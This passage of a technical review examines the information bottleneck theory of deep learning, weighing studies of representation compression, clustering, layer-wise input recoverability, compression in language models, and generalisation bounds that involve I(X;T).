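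Compression did not always follow the two-phase pattern reported in 2017. In the three examples plotted in detail, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. One possible explanation is that random starting weights give binary units nearly random patterns, which carry a lot of information about the input. In an ordinary network, small random weights produce small activations that fall into few bins, so the rise in the 2017 plots may also be partly due to binning. In a CIFAR-10 network, I(X;T) also fell before most of the label information had appeared.

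To test the link with generalisation, Nothnagel and Geiger ranked the networks in each group by I(X;T) and by accuracy on held-out data at the end of training. A positive correlation between the two rankings means that networks with more compressed representations tended to be less accurate.

| Data | Network | Rank correlation, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | Four narrow layers | 0.55 |
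| MNIST | Wide first layer, then three of 20 units and one of 10 | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet5 (convolutional) | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Hourglass | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Small | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with narrower layers | 0.49 |

Across all 19 combinations of network and layer, twelve correlations were significantly positive, four significantly negative and three unclear. The evidence against compression is weaker than this count suggests. Four of the twelve positive results come from groups where the researchers varied one layer's width from 2 to 10 units. A layer of two binary units can pass on only four patterns, too few to separate ten classes, so low information and low accuracy go together by construction. Two more positive results come from layers too wide for reliable estimates. Excluding these leaves six positive results and four negative ones.

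The sign of the correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy also depends on the range of settings tested. In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, stronger weight decay moved I(X;T) steadily in one direction, while accuracy first improved and then declined. Testing only weak penalties would therefore give the opposite correlation to testing only strong ones. Nothnagel and Geiger's explanation is that a representation can lose information either because the network has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task.

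### Information compression against clustering

Goldfeld's team had found that I(X;T) fell when clusters of same-class activations tightened. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* tested this link in about 500 trained networks, spanning eight architectures and five datasets of images and text. The researchers measured clustering as the variance within each pair of classes divided by the squared distance between their centres, averaged over all pairs. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters.

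A toy model shows why the two kinds of compression can diverge. If the encodings of a class have standard deviation s and the network then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation n, each dimension carries 0.5 ln(1 + s²/n²) nats about the input within that class.

| Spread s | Noise n | Width of the noisy cluster | Information per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
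| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The information depends only on the ratio of spread to noise. Tightening the clusters lowers the information if the noise is fixed, as in Goldfeld's networks, but the information rises if the noise shrinks faster than the clusters.

In half of the setups, the network learned how much noise to add to each input. The training objective combined a penalty on I(X;T|Y), the information about the input beyond the label, with a classification loss weighted by β. On the training data, information and the clustering measure had a rank correlation of −0.75, so tighter clusters went with more information. The other setups used Gaussian dropout of fixed strength and added a term to the objective, weighted by λ, that encouraged or discouraged clustering. In these setups, the correlation was −0.46.

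The value was negative (−0.54) for the CIFAR-100 networks with dropout, but positive (0.27 and 0.37) for two sets of networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Those two sets differed in α, which controls how quickly the clustering term levels off. The researchers suspect that a third factor, perhaps how well the network generalises, drives both kinds of compression.

Their own figures suggest that the training settings drive both information and clustering. In the first group, β had a correlation of 0.76 with information and −0.99 with the clustering measure. The product of these is −0.75, which matches the reported correlation between information and clustering. In the dropout group, the correlations for λ were −0.48 and 0.96, and their product, −0.46, also matches the reported value. The pooled data therefore give no sign of a link beyond the effect of changing β or λ. Another link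 could still exist, because these settings determine clustering so closely that little variation is left to test for one.

The correlations with accuracy also depended on whether β or λ varied. When β varied, more accurate networks had tighter clusters (−0.89 on the training data) and more information (0.59). Accuracy had almost no relation to clustering (−0.05) and only a weak one to information (−0.17) when λ varied.

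The dropout results also depend on a difficult estimate. The researchers tried MINE on ResNet-18 representations of CIFAR-10 images, but it hardly converged. They instead fitted one density model to T and another to T given X, and took the difference between the two entropies. The resulting estimates were orders of magnitude above the log of the number of classes, and therefore far above ln N, which is 10.8 nats for 50,000 training images. Values that high rest entirely on the assumption that the fitted densities have the right shape. Comparing networks requires only that the estimates rank them correctly, a weaker requirement but still an untested one.

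### What a layer keeps of its own input

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi replaced mutual information with recoverability, which is easier to measure. A convolutional layer processes its input one small patch at a time. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct 40,000 patches from the layer's output. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reconstructs on 8,000 new patches, where 1 means perfect reconstruction.

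The measurements covered nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and four trained on CIFAR. Among layers that cover more than one pixel, recoverability in seven of the ImageNet networks fell from near 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. Much of this fall comes from the architecture. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of directions needed to describe 98% of the variance in the patches, divided by the number of output channels. When a layer has at least as many channels as its input has directions, a linear decoder can recover nearly everything, at any depth.

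To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues gave the same patches to a layer with random weights. The trained weights preserved less than the random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten negative differences were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which the team treats as within the decoder's margin of error.

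They then copied one property of the trained weights at a time into the random layer. Copying how often each unit is active lowered recoverability in all 13 networks, and so did copying the singular values, which set how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. Copying the singular vectors, which set the directions, raised recoverability in 11. Training therefore has effects that raise recoverability and effects that lower it. In ResNet50, these nearly cancel, leaving a difference of −0.003.

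This is good evidence that training often makes a layer's input slightly harder to reconstruct, but not that it compresses information. A linear decoder can miss information that a stronger one would find, and variance is a poor guide to importance. The measure also covers only one layer at a time. In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100, but the gap was almost the same when that layer had random weights. The gap came from the output of earlier layers, perhaps because ten classes occupy fewer directions than a hundred. High recoverability in a late layer can therefore mean that its input contained little that could be lost.

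### Language models as lossy compression

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, ICLR 2026) makes the largest claim since 2017, that language models learn an optimal compression of their training data. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, an open model with saved training stages, the estimated information about the output rose first. Information about the input then fell slowly for most of training, starting around when the loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the supposed optimum.

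The quantity they measured is not I(X;T) for the whole input. They calculated it in five steps:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw a set of random directions and divide each activation among them, with the largest shares going to the closest directions.
3. Average these shares over all activations in a layer, and express the entropy of the result as a fraction of its maximum.
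4. Do the same separately for the activations at each token, and average those entropies according to how common the tokens are.
5. Subtract the second figure from the first and average over the layers.

The "input" here is the current token, or in some analyses the last two to four tokens, and the "output" is the text that follows, cut to the same length. The estimates used 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. Conklin and colleagues say that their values allow comparisons on the same data, but they do not claim to estimate the true entropy.

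Unlike estimates from fixed bins, this method's estimates do not change when all the activations are shrunk or stretched, so growing weights alone cannot produce the curves. But a fall in the estimate need not mean that the model forgets its input. Early in training, the activations at the token "bank" might be nearly the same everywhere. Once the model uses context, they differ between "river bank" and "savings bank". They then spread over more directions and the estimate falls, although each activation reveals more about the whole passage. Conklin and colleagues found that in larger models, a greater share of the measured information is about context and a smaller share is about the token itself.

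The claim of optimality also relies on a limit that need not hold for language models. Conklin and colleagues cite the data processing inequality and treat the line where information about input and output is equal as the limit of compression. That theorem applies if the representation depends on the output only through the labelled input, but a language model's activations depend on the whole preceding passage. Suppose that an earlier token determines the next one and the current token, which is the labelled input, is unrelated to both. An activation that stores only the earlier token has information about the output and none about the labelled input, so it lies beyond the limit. Conklin and colleagues also acknowledge that the true frontier can lie below the line, so the distance to the line is not the distance to the best possible compression.

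They then compared 47 models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Average performance had a rank correlation of −0.38 with information about the current token, 0.08 with information about the next one and 0.52 with the ratio of the second to the first. The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with how well the activations separate answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. Better models thus tend to have a higher ratio, but the models also differ in their data, training methods and developers, so the comparison cannot show that compression caused the better performance.

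Conklin (2026) points out in a companion essay, *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, that tens of terabytes of text produce a model of a few gigabytes. Training therefore compresses the data into the weights, but this could happen while every layer kept the model's current input fully distinguishable from other inputs, so the size comparison has no bearing on I(X;T).

### Does theory link low I(X;T) to generalisation?

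Tishby had argued that each bit of compression is worth about as much as doubling the training set. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, proved a version of this for features that are fixed before anyone sees the training data. If the features have an entropy of H bits, the number of examples sufficient for an error within ε of the training error, with probability 1 − δ, is

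[2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε².

Fewer bits exponentially reduce the number of examples needed, but the error tolerance ε also appears in the exponent, which Tishby's argument omitted. This dependence on ε is unavoidable. For some distributions with H = 2 bits, guaranteeing an error within 0.01 requires at least 2¹⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰.

The guarantee does not hold when the network learns its features from the same training data, as deep networks do. For example, a layer could output the correct label for every training example and a label chosen in advance by coin flip for every other input. Its output carries at most one bit of information about the input. For the 2017 task, Tishby's formula would limit this layer's generalisation error to 0.017, but if the two classes are equally common, it mislabels half of all new inputs. Low I(X;T) is therefore not sufficient for generalisation.

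Compression isn't necessary for generalisation either. RevNets are image classifiers built largely from reversible blocks, whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, so little information can be lost between layers. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* cites them as networks that generalise as well as the best of their time despite having little capacity for tight clustering.

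Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, reviewed the generalisation bounds that contain I(X;T) and found them unconvincing. One, from 2018, adds a term of order |T|/√n, where |T| is the number of values the representation can take and n is the number of training examples. For ten binary units and 60,000 examples, this term is 1,024/245, or about 4.2 before constant factors, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. They also object that I(X;T) cannot reflect how simple the boundary between classes is, because invertible maps leave it unchanged.

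Their alternative considers the representations of all the training examples and an equally large set of test examples together. It measures how far their joint distribution departs from a reference distribution that treats the two sets alike. For K classes, the expected gap between test and training error is then at most

2 √[(2D + K + 2) / n],

where D is that departure in nats. With ten classes and 60,000 training examples, a guarantee of 10 percentage points requires D to be no more than 69 nats for the whole collection. The layer that memorises labels fails this requirement by a wide margin, because it treats training examples differently from new ones. I(X;T) cannot detect that difference, since it counts how much a layer keeps about an input without regard to whether the layer would treat a new input in the same way.
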